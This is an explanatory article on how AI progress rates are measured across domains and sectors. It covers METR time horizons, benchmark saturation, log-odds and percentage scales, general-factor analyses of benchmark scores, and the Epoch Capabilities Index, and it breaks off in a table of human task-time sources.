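# Measuring how fast AI improves in different sectors of the economy

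## What it means for AI to improve faster in one sector than another

The rate of AI progress in a sector is how fast AI systems get better at that sector's work. Estimates of this rate differ widely between fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every 3 months on mock papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. At those rates, it grows 16-fold in a year for mathematics and about 1.5-fold for driving. METR used a separate method for the Tesla data and warns that any single result is fairly noisy, but it would take a lot of noise to explain a gap that large.

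Mathematics contests and one car maker's software are not sectors, so a few terms must be clarified before results like these can support a claim about finance or transport.

### Sectors, occupations, tasks and domains

A sector is a division of the economy used in official statistics, such as finance or health care. An occupation is a kind of job, such as nurse or accountant, and the same occupation turns up in many sectors. A task is one piece of an occupation's work, such as checking an invoice. Most researchers in this area take their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), O\*NET covers over 900 occupations and more than 20,000 tasks and broader work activities. It also groups occupations into broad job families, such as Legal or Management.

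A domain, unlike a sector, is a kind of task that a test covers, such as mathematics or computer use. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Domains and sectors do not correspond one-to-one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), has a finance section with tests on tax questions, mortgage tax certificates and long credit agreements. Every company that files a tax return has a use for the ability to answer tax questions, whatever its sector. Banks also employ programmers, so coding benchmarks are relevant to finance even though nobody classifies them as finance tests.

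The mix of tasks in a sector can greatly affect its measured rate of AI improvement. Suppose a bank's staff spend 20% of their hours on programming and a hospital's staff spend 2%. In one year, AI's success rate on programming tasks rises by 50 percentage points, and nothing else changes. The average success rate, weighted by hours, then rises by 10 points at the bank and 1 point at the hospital. By this measure, AI has improved ten times as fast in finance as in health care, even though nobody has built anything specifically for either sector.

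Real sectors overlap a good deal in this way. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson and Jaffe, 2025) sorted 200,000 anonymous conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by the O\*NET work activities that the AI assisted or performed. People used it most often and most successfully to create, process and communicate information. Most occupations involve some of this work, so the paper found that AI was widely applicable across sectors.

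Labels can also mislead in the other direction. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI answers to thousands of O\*NET tasks. They found 69.0% of answers usable without edits in the job family Installation, Maintenance, and Repair, but only 49.8% in Legal. The study included only tasks that a language model can address through text, so the 69.0% covers the written part of a mechanic's job and leaves out the manual work. The two figures are therefore not evidence that AI is better at repairing equipment than at drafting contracts.

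### Level, rate and lag

People mix up three quantities when they say one domain is "ahead" of another. The level is how good AI is in a domain now. The rate is how fast that level changes. The lag is how many months ago AI in the leading domain was at the level it has now reached in the trailing one.

Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through a screen or browser, illustrates the difference between level, rate and lag. In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon for computer use was roughly a fiftieth of the horizon in mathematics, science questions and coding, but that the doubling times were similar. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each. This fits METR's estimate of a lag of about two years. The level was therefore far lower, but the rate was about the same, and the lag stayed roughly constant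 as both domains improved. A general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension behind most of the differences between models' scores, would be expected to produce this parallel improvement. The lag may still have a cause specific to computer use. OSWorld, a paper introducing a computer-use benchmark of the same name, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Stanford HAI has since reported a score of 66.3% on the benchmark, within 6 percentage points of human performance.

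AI may perform about equally well in two domains but improve at different rates, which a comparison of scores from a single date would not show. On Terminal-Bench, where AI agents do developer tasks such as compiling code and setting up servers, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026. On TaxEval, a set of over 1,500 tax questions, the best score in early 2026 was 77.1%, but a November 2024 version of GPT-4o had already scored 74.5%.

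The slow rise in tax scores may reflect the limits of the test rather than a stall in AI's progress. The page for Vals AI's *TaxEval* gives a top score of 80.38% on 1 September 2026. The company no longer runs the test on new models because it considers performance saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. Saturation at 80% is a little odd, since a fifth of the answers still count as wrong. Some of these errors may come from faults in the questions or the marking.

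AI can be far behind in a sector and still improve fast, as household robotics in simulation shows. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics contest set in simulated homes, fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) cited this result in April as a 12% success rate on real household tasks, although they were simulated. By November, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reported 41.2% for the system that came second in the next edition. That edition had 100 tasks in seven simulated houses, up from 50 tasks in three, and tighter time limits (Stanford, *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, 2026). The larger set was evidently not easier, because *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% for another system on the original 50 tasks. That system was tested on published versions of the tasks, not the private ones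 that decided the ranking.

### How the scale changes the answer

So far, "rate" has mostly meant a change in percentages. This choice of measure can determine which domain appears to improve faster. The following example compares two invented domains, A and B, over the same year.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Success before | 50% | 90% |
| Success after | 70% | 96% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 6 |
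| Share of failures removed | 40% | 60% |
| Odds of success, before and after | 1 and 2.33 | 9 and 24 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Measured in percentage points, AI improved more than three times as fast in sector A as in sector B, because its success rate rose by 20 points in A and 6 in B. Measured by the proportional drop in failures, it improved faster in B. Failures fell from 50 in a hundred to 30 in A, a 40% reduction, and from 10 to 4 in B, a 60% reduction.

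Log-odds also put B ahead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 90% success means odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the chance of success. Domain A goes from ln(1) = 0 to ln(2.33) = 0.85. Domain B goes from ln(9) = 2.20 to ln(24) = 3.18, a gain of 0.98. The attraction of this scale is that it has no ceiling. Domain B could never have gained 20 percentage points, because only 10 were left, whereas log-odds can go on rising as failures get rarer.

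The logistic curve converts log-odds back into percentages. It is shaped like a stretched S, steep around 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Domain A is on the steep part and domain B is on the upper flat part. If A had gained 0.98, as B did, it would have reached about 73%, and if B had gained 0.85, as A did, it would have reached about 95.5%. The effect on a trend over several years is larger. A system that starts at log-odds of −3 and gains exactly 1 every year would have success rates of about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, with yearly gains of about 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the percentages would report a breakthrough in the middle years and a slowdown at the end, even though the gain in log-odds was the same every year.

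Real results can reverse in the same way. Stanford HAI has the best score on MathArena, a running collection of fresh contest problems, going from about 83% to 97% at the end of 2025, a gain of 14 points. The household robots' move from 12.4% to 41.2% is twice as large in points, about 29. In log-odds the mathematics gain is the bigger one, about 1.9 against 1.6. (The robots took a year over theirs and the mathematics models a month, so as a rate mathematics wins on either scale. Only the size of the gain is in dispute.)

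Researchers use the same curve to describe how success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of an acceptable answer are 0.27 lower for a task ten times as long. This lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points at their average of 60%, but would lower it by only about 1.4 points for a system at 95%. METR also fits curves of this family and notes that they have long been used in item response theory, the statistics behind the design of human exams. In that theory, a person's chance of answering correctly depends on their ability relative to the question's difficulty.

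The best scale depends on the purpose. A firm that earns money on each completed task gains more from the 20 extra points in domain A, while one that pays to fix every failure may care more about domain B, where the repair bill fell by 60%. Log-odds suit a researcher who wants to know whether ability is growing steadily, but they rest on the assumption that the curve runs from 0% to 100%, and on many tests it doesn't. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and METR adds a term to its model to account for this. Faulty questions can also lower the maximum score. A review cited by Stanford HAI found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a flawless system scores about 90%, so log-odds stop rising near 2.2 however much a system improves.

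### Capability and adoption

Everything above concerns capability, or what a system can do. Adoption, or what people use it for, can grow at a different rate. METR found that driving improved slowly compared with other domains, yet Stanford HAI reports that weekly paid trips in California by Waymo, a robotaxi company, rose from near zero in mid-2023 to about 283,880 in late 2025. METR measured a different company's system, but capability and adoption can diverge even for a single system, because trip counts also depend on fleet size, the number of cities served and permits. Tesla, for example, could have no such trips in California, however good its software, because the state's regulator had not approved it to offer an autonomous passenger service.

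Adoption also differs between countries where people can buy largely the same models, so capability can hardly be the reason. Lynch reports that 61% of the population uses generative AI in Singapore, compared with 28.3% in the United States. She adds that the pace of uptake correlates strongly with national income per person.

### Three meanings of "uneven"

People who call AI progress uneven may be making any of three claims. One is that at a given moment AI is good at some things and poor at others, which is commonly called the "jagged frontier". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment that gave rise to the phrase, in which 758 consultants worked with an AI model. They did much better on tasks within the model's reach and worse on a task of similar difficulty outside it. Performance is also uneven within a single domain. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons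 of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Saying that AI improves at unequal rates means that some domains are pulling away from others or catching up with them. METR's figures of 3 months and 20 months are evidence of this, while its computer-use result shows that levels can differ enormously even when rates do not. Some authors expect the spread in rates to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines what might happen if AI speeds up its own development, and considers this more likely at first in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. AI could then solve long-standing problems in mathematics while still progressing slowly in messier fields.

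Unequal effects are differences in what happens to people and firms. Lynch reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped nearly 20% since 2024 while the headcount of their older colleagues grew, and that physicians in several hospital systems spent up to 83% less time writing notes. Whether AI caused the fall in employment is a separate question, but even effects that AI clearly caused would be weak evidence of how fast it is improving in a sector. Suppose AI improves at the same speed in two domains but is two years behind in one of them, and firms start relying on it in each domain once it succeeds 90% of the time. For two years after the leading domain reaches 90%, it will show large effects and the other will show none.

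### Tests, deployment data and expert judgement

Evidence on these claims comes from tests, deployment data and expert judgement. Because these sources measure different things, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends a portfolio of measures, each with a stated role. It also treats the monitoring of AI systems after release as a separate layer of measurement.

Tests give the most direct evidence of capability, and researchers can repeat them on each new model, so they are the natural source for rates of improvement. Their weakness is that they differ from real work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns against treating a benchmark score as the capability itself. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones in the same domain, because they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easier for developers to train models on such tasks.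 It also thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, which would bias any collection of tests towards fast rates. Instead of an automatic answer key, Mertens and colleagues use workers with experience of the job, who rate each answer from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the answer is usable as it stands.

Deployment data are records of use, such as robotaxi trips or chatbot conversations. They come from real work, but they reflect both adoption and capability, which are hard to separate. Tomlinson and Jaffe found that AI's applicability to occupations rose over their nine months of data, and they attributed this mainly to people using AI for more varied tasks. Such a rise could happen because models improved or because users learned what existing models could do.

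Expert judgement includes forecasts and exposure ratings, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Some raters follow a formal procedure; *Where can AI be used?* mentions a 21-step rubric for deciding which O\*NET tasks machine learning could perform. Expert judgement is the least direct evidence, but raters can apply it to any occupation on the list, including management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR concedes that the benchmarks it compared leave out most of the key skills in these two occupations.

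## Whether one general capability lifts every domain

AI models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others, which is one reason to expect AI to improve at a similar rate everywhere. The argument has four steps:

1. Models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated.
2. One statistical factor accounts for most of the differences between models.
3. That factor is a general capability, and it rises as new models come out.
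4. So all domains improve together, at about the same rate.

There is good evidence that scores are correlated and that one factor dominates, but it is less clear that this factor is a single capability. Even if it is, the conclusion about rates doesn't follow, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvements.

### Correlated scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so rankings agree almost as closely across categories as within them. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight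 benchmarks, with an average of 0.82. The lowest correlation, 0.42, was between a test of common-sense reasoning and a set of competition mathematics problems.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks are similarly higher when the results span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

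Krakauer tested how much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from scores rising over time, using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. He fitted a straight-line time trend to each benchmark and measured how far each model scored above or below the trend for its release date. With the trend removed, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. Models that are unusually good at mathematics for their release date therefore tend to be unusually good at coding and science questions too.

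### How much one factor explains

Researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of unobserved quantities that could have produced a set of correlations. With one factor, the model is

z = λf + e

where z is an AI model's standardised score on a benchmark, f is its level on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor) and e is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. Standardising a score means subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.

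Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models with the same harness (software, tools and budget). On 6 July 2026 the leaderboard held 548 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores and used 12 benchmarks. Four of these are "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid or multi-step work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench, τ³-Banking (banking workflows) and τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools while talking to a simulated customer. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

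Random data also produce factors by chance, so Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of random datasets of the same size. A factor's size is usually measured by its eigenvalue, which would be 12 here if one factor fully explained all 12 benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its random threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the test supported one factor.

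Zhu extracted three factors, because a single factor would by definition account for 100% of the variance that the factors explain. The three factors' squared loadings summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounts for 74.5% (7.79/10.45) of the explained variance.

Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this first factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the time trend lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. The share would have collapsed if the factor were only a shared time trend, and stayed the same if it were unrelated to time. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points before seeing the data, and reported the prediction as failed. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the narrow miss means little. When Zhu counted each underlying model only once, the fall was 24.1 points. Removing the trend also removes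 real progress, since newer models are better partly because of better data and training.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors, these benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did a test of broad knowledge and a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu classed as scientific coding. That factor looks more like skill at multi-step computer work than anything specific to the economy, and it was strongly correlated with another of the three.

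Zhu got a different answer by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The reduction was no larger for economic benchmarks than for the other eight, where it averaged 0.048. It also appeared only with linear prediction methods. The simple average predicted better with methods built on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

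The two tests can disagree because, with 96 configurations, a second factor must be fairly large to stand out from random noise, while even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. A buyer choosing between models could rely on one overall score for most purposes, but would lose some information about every kind of work, economic or not.

The number of factors found also varies between studies. Zhu's review of earlier research includes one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that used a looser rule for keeping factors and found eight among 60. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 openly available models. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark gave the best combination of fit and prediction. They also found that larger models do better in general, but that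 gains from size on one benchmark can go with lower performance on another.

### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023–2024 and has since weakened relative to specialised abilities. For each period, he measured the share of variance that the first principal component explained across four benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding. Principal components are similar to factors but also include some variance specific to single tests.

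| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fall from 92% to 64% would matter if it were reliable, but it comes from comparing eight models with only four. Even if four models' scores on four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points always lie close to some line or plane. Krakauer himself notes that parallel analysis is impossible on a sample this small and that he cannot confirm a second factor.

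The evidence for a smaller decline is somewhat better. On five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the 2023–2024 period and 77% in the middle of 2024, with seven models each time. Both periods came before reasoning models, so reasoning training cannot have caused this part of the decline. Krakauer suggests that laboratories had begun to use different designs and to specialise. His test for a break in the trend was significant in early 2024, but it used a growing sample that kept nearly all the same models from one step to the next. He warns that this can make a general time trend look like a real change in structure.

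When Krakauer pooled all models up to each date, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance. Such a sample keeps the weak early models, and the wide gap between them and later models hides smaller differences among recent ones. In Zhu's data, which are more recent and include many more models, the first component still explained 79.4% of the variance in July 2026, nearly two years after reasoning models appeared. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but the general factor has clearly not disappeared.

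Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten pairs became negative, with an average of −0.24, which he interprets as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. Most of this negative correlation is an arithmetic result of removing the component. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in it, so each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 if they vary equally. The pattern among the pairs is more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school arithmetic and coding (0.53), which suggests two modest clusters of ability beneath the general factor.

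### From a factor to a capability

Even a strong factor may have no single cause. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed general intelligence as the cause. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small, separate abilities. Krakauer applies this distinction to AI, where the factor might reflect a shared mechanism for reasoning, or overlapping training data and the fact that later models are better at most things.

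If a laboratory pays for better mathematics data and better legal data before every release, its models' scores in the two fields will rise together, even though neither improvement contributed to the other. If the laboratory later stops paying for legal data, progress in law could stall while mathematics keeps improving. This would be less likely if a shared reasoning ability were driving both scores, but the strong past correlation between them would look the same in either case.

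The factor also describes only the tests used to calculate it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor in 156 models' results on ten benchmarks, then gave ten models adapted versions of tests that psychologists use on people. One test involves searching boxes for hidden tokens while trying not to reopen empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description with the same information. Eleven human participants did about equally well with images and text. An AI model can therefore score high on the general factor and still do poorly on a simple task that standard benchmarks leave out, and many tasks in real jobs are like this.

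### Correlation and the size of steps

Assume now that the factor really is one capability and that it rises steadily. It still doesn't follow that domains improve at the same rate. Take four models, released a year apart, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Law | Mathematics, standardised | Law, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
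| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The correlation between mathematics and law is exactly 1, and a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet the models gain 3 points a year in mathematics and 1 point a year in law. The difference disappears when the scores are standardised, which is the first thing a researcher does in this kind of analysis. Undoing that step recovers the rate:

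yearly gain on a benchmark = s × λ × yearly gain in the factor

Here s is the standard deviation of scores on that benchmark. In the example, s is three times as large for mathematics as for law. Both domains have the same loading λ and share the factor, so the difference in speed comes entirely from s, which does not affect the correlations.

A high correlation between domains limits how uneven progress can be. If the correlation were 1, law would have improved whenever mathematics did, and the ratio between their speeds would have stayed the same. Correlations of around 0.7 or 0.8 allow some exceptions to both, but make it unlikely that most models in the sample improved in one domain and got worse in the other. We can't tell from these correlations whether one domain improves twice or ten times as fast as another.

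In Krakauer's data, MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MATH, the competition mathematics test, have almost the same weight in the first component, but MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year while MATH scores rose by about 34. Some of this gap may come from the percentage scale, since Krakauer's fitted curve for the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%, while the best MATH scores were still rising in a straight line. The correlation would be high either way, so a researcher would have to study the scores and the scale to find out whether the scale explains some of the gap.

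METR found similar doubling times for computer use and mathematics, but a much slower rate for self-driving. A single general factor is compatible with both results and with almost any other set of rates, so the existence of such a factor is weak evidence that all domains improve at the same rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number meant to represent its general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because benchmarks become saturated within a few years at most, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Some models in between have taken both old and new tests, and their results connect the two. The paper linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores.

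The formula has three parameters:

expected score = σ( α(C − D) )

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, so α(C − D) is the expected score in log-odds. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones.

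The slope is the least obvious of the three. Suppose two benchmarks have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.1 and 0.2. If a model family goes from 10 points below that difficulty to 10 points above it, its score rises from 27% to 73% on the benchmark with the lower slope and from 12% to 88% on the other. In log-odds the gains are 2 and 4, so progress is twice as fast on the second benchmark even though the underlying capability is the same. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the slope depends on how the difficulty of a benchmark's questions is distributed. If the questions are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them quite suddenly.

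The capability scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves all expected scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives a model a value only if the model has scores on at least four benchmarks, and warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

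Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index could accelerate even if progress in less well-covered fields, such as nursing or logistics, did not.

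Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. They used one because it was the simplest option, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explains 81% of the variance on average. Its errors show some specialisation, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than expected on a test of fixing software bugs and worse on one that requires understanding images. The reverse was true of Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the same pattern as a second, borderline significant component, in which models are good at multi-step agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because Claude models show this profile most clearly.

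### Why the domain versions share one pace

Epoch AI also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It warns against using them to compare how fast the three domains improve over the long term, because the method makes all three versions rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

The reason is in how Epoch AI calculates them. It first fits the general index to all benchmarks together, and this gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. For the mathematics version it keeps those two values fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. Suppose that the general index rises by 10 points in a year, while log-odds rise by 2 on a mathematics test and by 1 on a software test. To fit both tests with one capability, the general index has to give mathematics a slope of 0.2 and software a slope of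 0.1. The domain versions then divide by these slopes:

- mathematics: 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points
- software: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 points

Mathematics improved twice as fast in log-odds, but both indices show a gain of 10 because the general fit treats the extra speed as a property of the mathematics test. In real data, the estimated test difficulties can also hide some of the extra speed. If models quickly master a series of progressively harder mathematics tests, the fit can place those tests close together on the scale.

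The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so for the cybersecurity version Epoch AI adds 34 and refits everything. It then follows the same procedure, so the same restriction applies.

The domain versions can still show a model's relative strengths. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. The domain versions can also reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or a family of models that goes from weak to strong in it, because the fixed slopes reflect all models together and do not adjust to a change in just one model.

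Measuring how fast AI improves in one domain requires a scale built only from results in that domain. To study whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI built a separate mathematics index from results on individual questions and analysed it alongside the general index. This avoids the circularity, but a point on a mathematics index has no fixed relation to a point on a similar index for law, so the two rates of improvement would still lack a common unit.

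### Four abilities and human landmarks

One possible common unit is the distance between groups of people, such as average adults and experts. A statistical model from August and September 2026 extends Epoch AI's approach in this direction. It uses four capabilities instead of one and adds nine human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

Human and AI results are hard to fit on one scale, because a single ranking can't put people above models for one test and below them for another. Average people solve nearly all the items in VPCT, a visual test of simple physics, and most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields score 22%, below the 25% that guessing would earn, while specialists score 81% and the best AI model 94.6%. Many AI models do well on the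 science questions and badly on the puzzles.

In the four-ability version, the expected score is

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ( a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d )

Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each a is that ability's weight in the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and c is the score guessing would earn. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

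| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average people, about level with skilled generalists | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology tests | Above every human group | None left |
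| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on them | No forecast |

These dates come from extending the recent trend on each axis in a straight line. Each date depends on both AI's level and its rate of improvement, so an early date need not mean fast progress. On the science axis, every AI model since 2023 scores above all the human groups. The researchers attribute this to the tests, which reward recall across a whole field, when even a specialist knows only part of it. Even if AI had improved slowly on this axis since 2023, it would still have passed the human groups here before it did on the other axes.

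The four axes are also based on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so many scores missing, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The researchers made the runs agree by adding two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last, by an amount that grows with the time between them. The second assumption is reasonable, but it matters when comparing rates of improvement because, where scores are missing, it builds in some improvement on every axis.

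With both assumptions in place, all ten runs produced the same four axes, but four of the runs put the human groups in different positions. Compared with the other six, these runs placed people much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. If those four runs are right, AI will soon pass every human group on agentic tasks but is still below average people on fluid intelligence. The two sets of runs fit the scores equally well and put the best AI models in the same positions.

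The uncertainty is therefore mostly about human performance. This makes speeds hard to compare, because the distance between human groups is the only unit that the four axes share. Even in the majority version, the 95% intervals for the crossing dates span several years. The researchers think that better measurements of human performance would narrow them most, especially on the agentic axis, where only a handful of results determine where the human groups sit.

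## Human working time as a common unit across domains

Measuring AI against groups of people only works if many people take the same tests, and few have. Working time is easier to collect. A researcher can time someone solving a mathematics problem, fixing a software bug or filling in a form on a website, and record every result in minutes. If an AI model completes half of the mathematics problems that take people an hour, and half of the website tasks that take people one minute, its horizon is 60 times as long in mathematics. Percentage scores don't allow this comparison, because 70% on an easy test may take less ability than 40% on a hard one.

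The minutes measure how long a person takes to do the task, not how long the AI takes. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the models complete. A task must be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the problems and finish in an hour.

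### From success rates to a horizon

To estimate a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The formula, as METR (2026) gives it, is

chance of success = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is again the logistic function. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The remaining parameter, β, is the success–duration slope. With logarithms to base 2, it is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. METR's average for software tasks is about 0.6. A model with a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of one hour would have these chances of success:

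| Human time | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

If a later model has the same slope and a four-hour horizon, the horizon has doubled twice, and the model has these same chances on tasks four times as long.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39. At a slope of 0.6, the model reaches this on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, or about 12 minutes. At a slope of 1.2, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes. Two domains with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in the length of task a firm could safely hand over. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Nobody can yet measure horizons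 at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

### How METR compared the domains

In its July 2025 cross-domain study, METR used published results on nine existing benchmarks instead of rerunning all the tests. Most of these benchmarks did not include human completion times for every task, so METR had to find or estimate the missing times.

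| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' times per question |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher's own times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Estimated split of a 180-minute exam into 15 questions |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | The same researcher's rough times from interview practice |
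| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in existing software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from screen images | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Robot tasks | Length of demonstrations |

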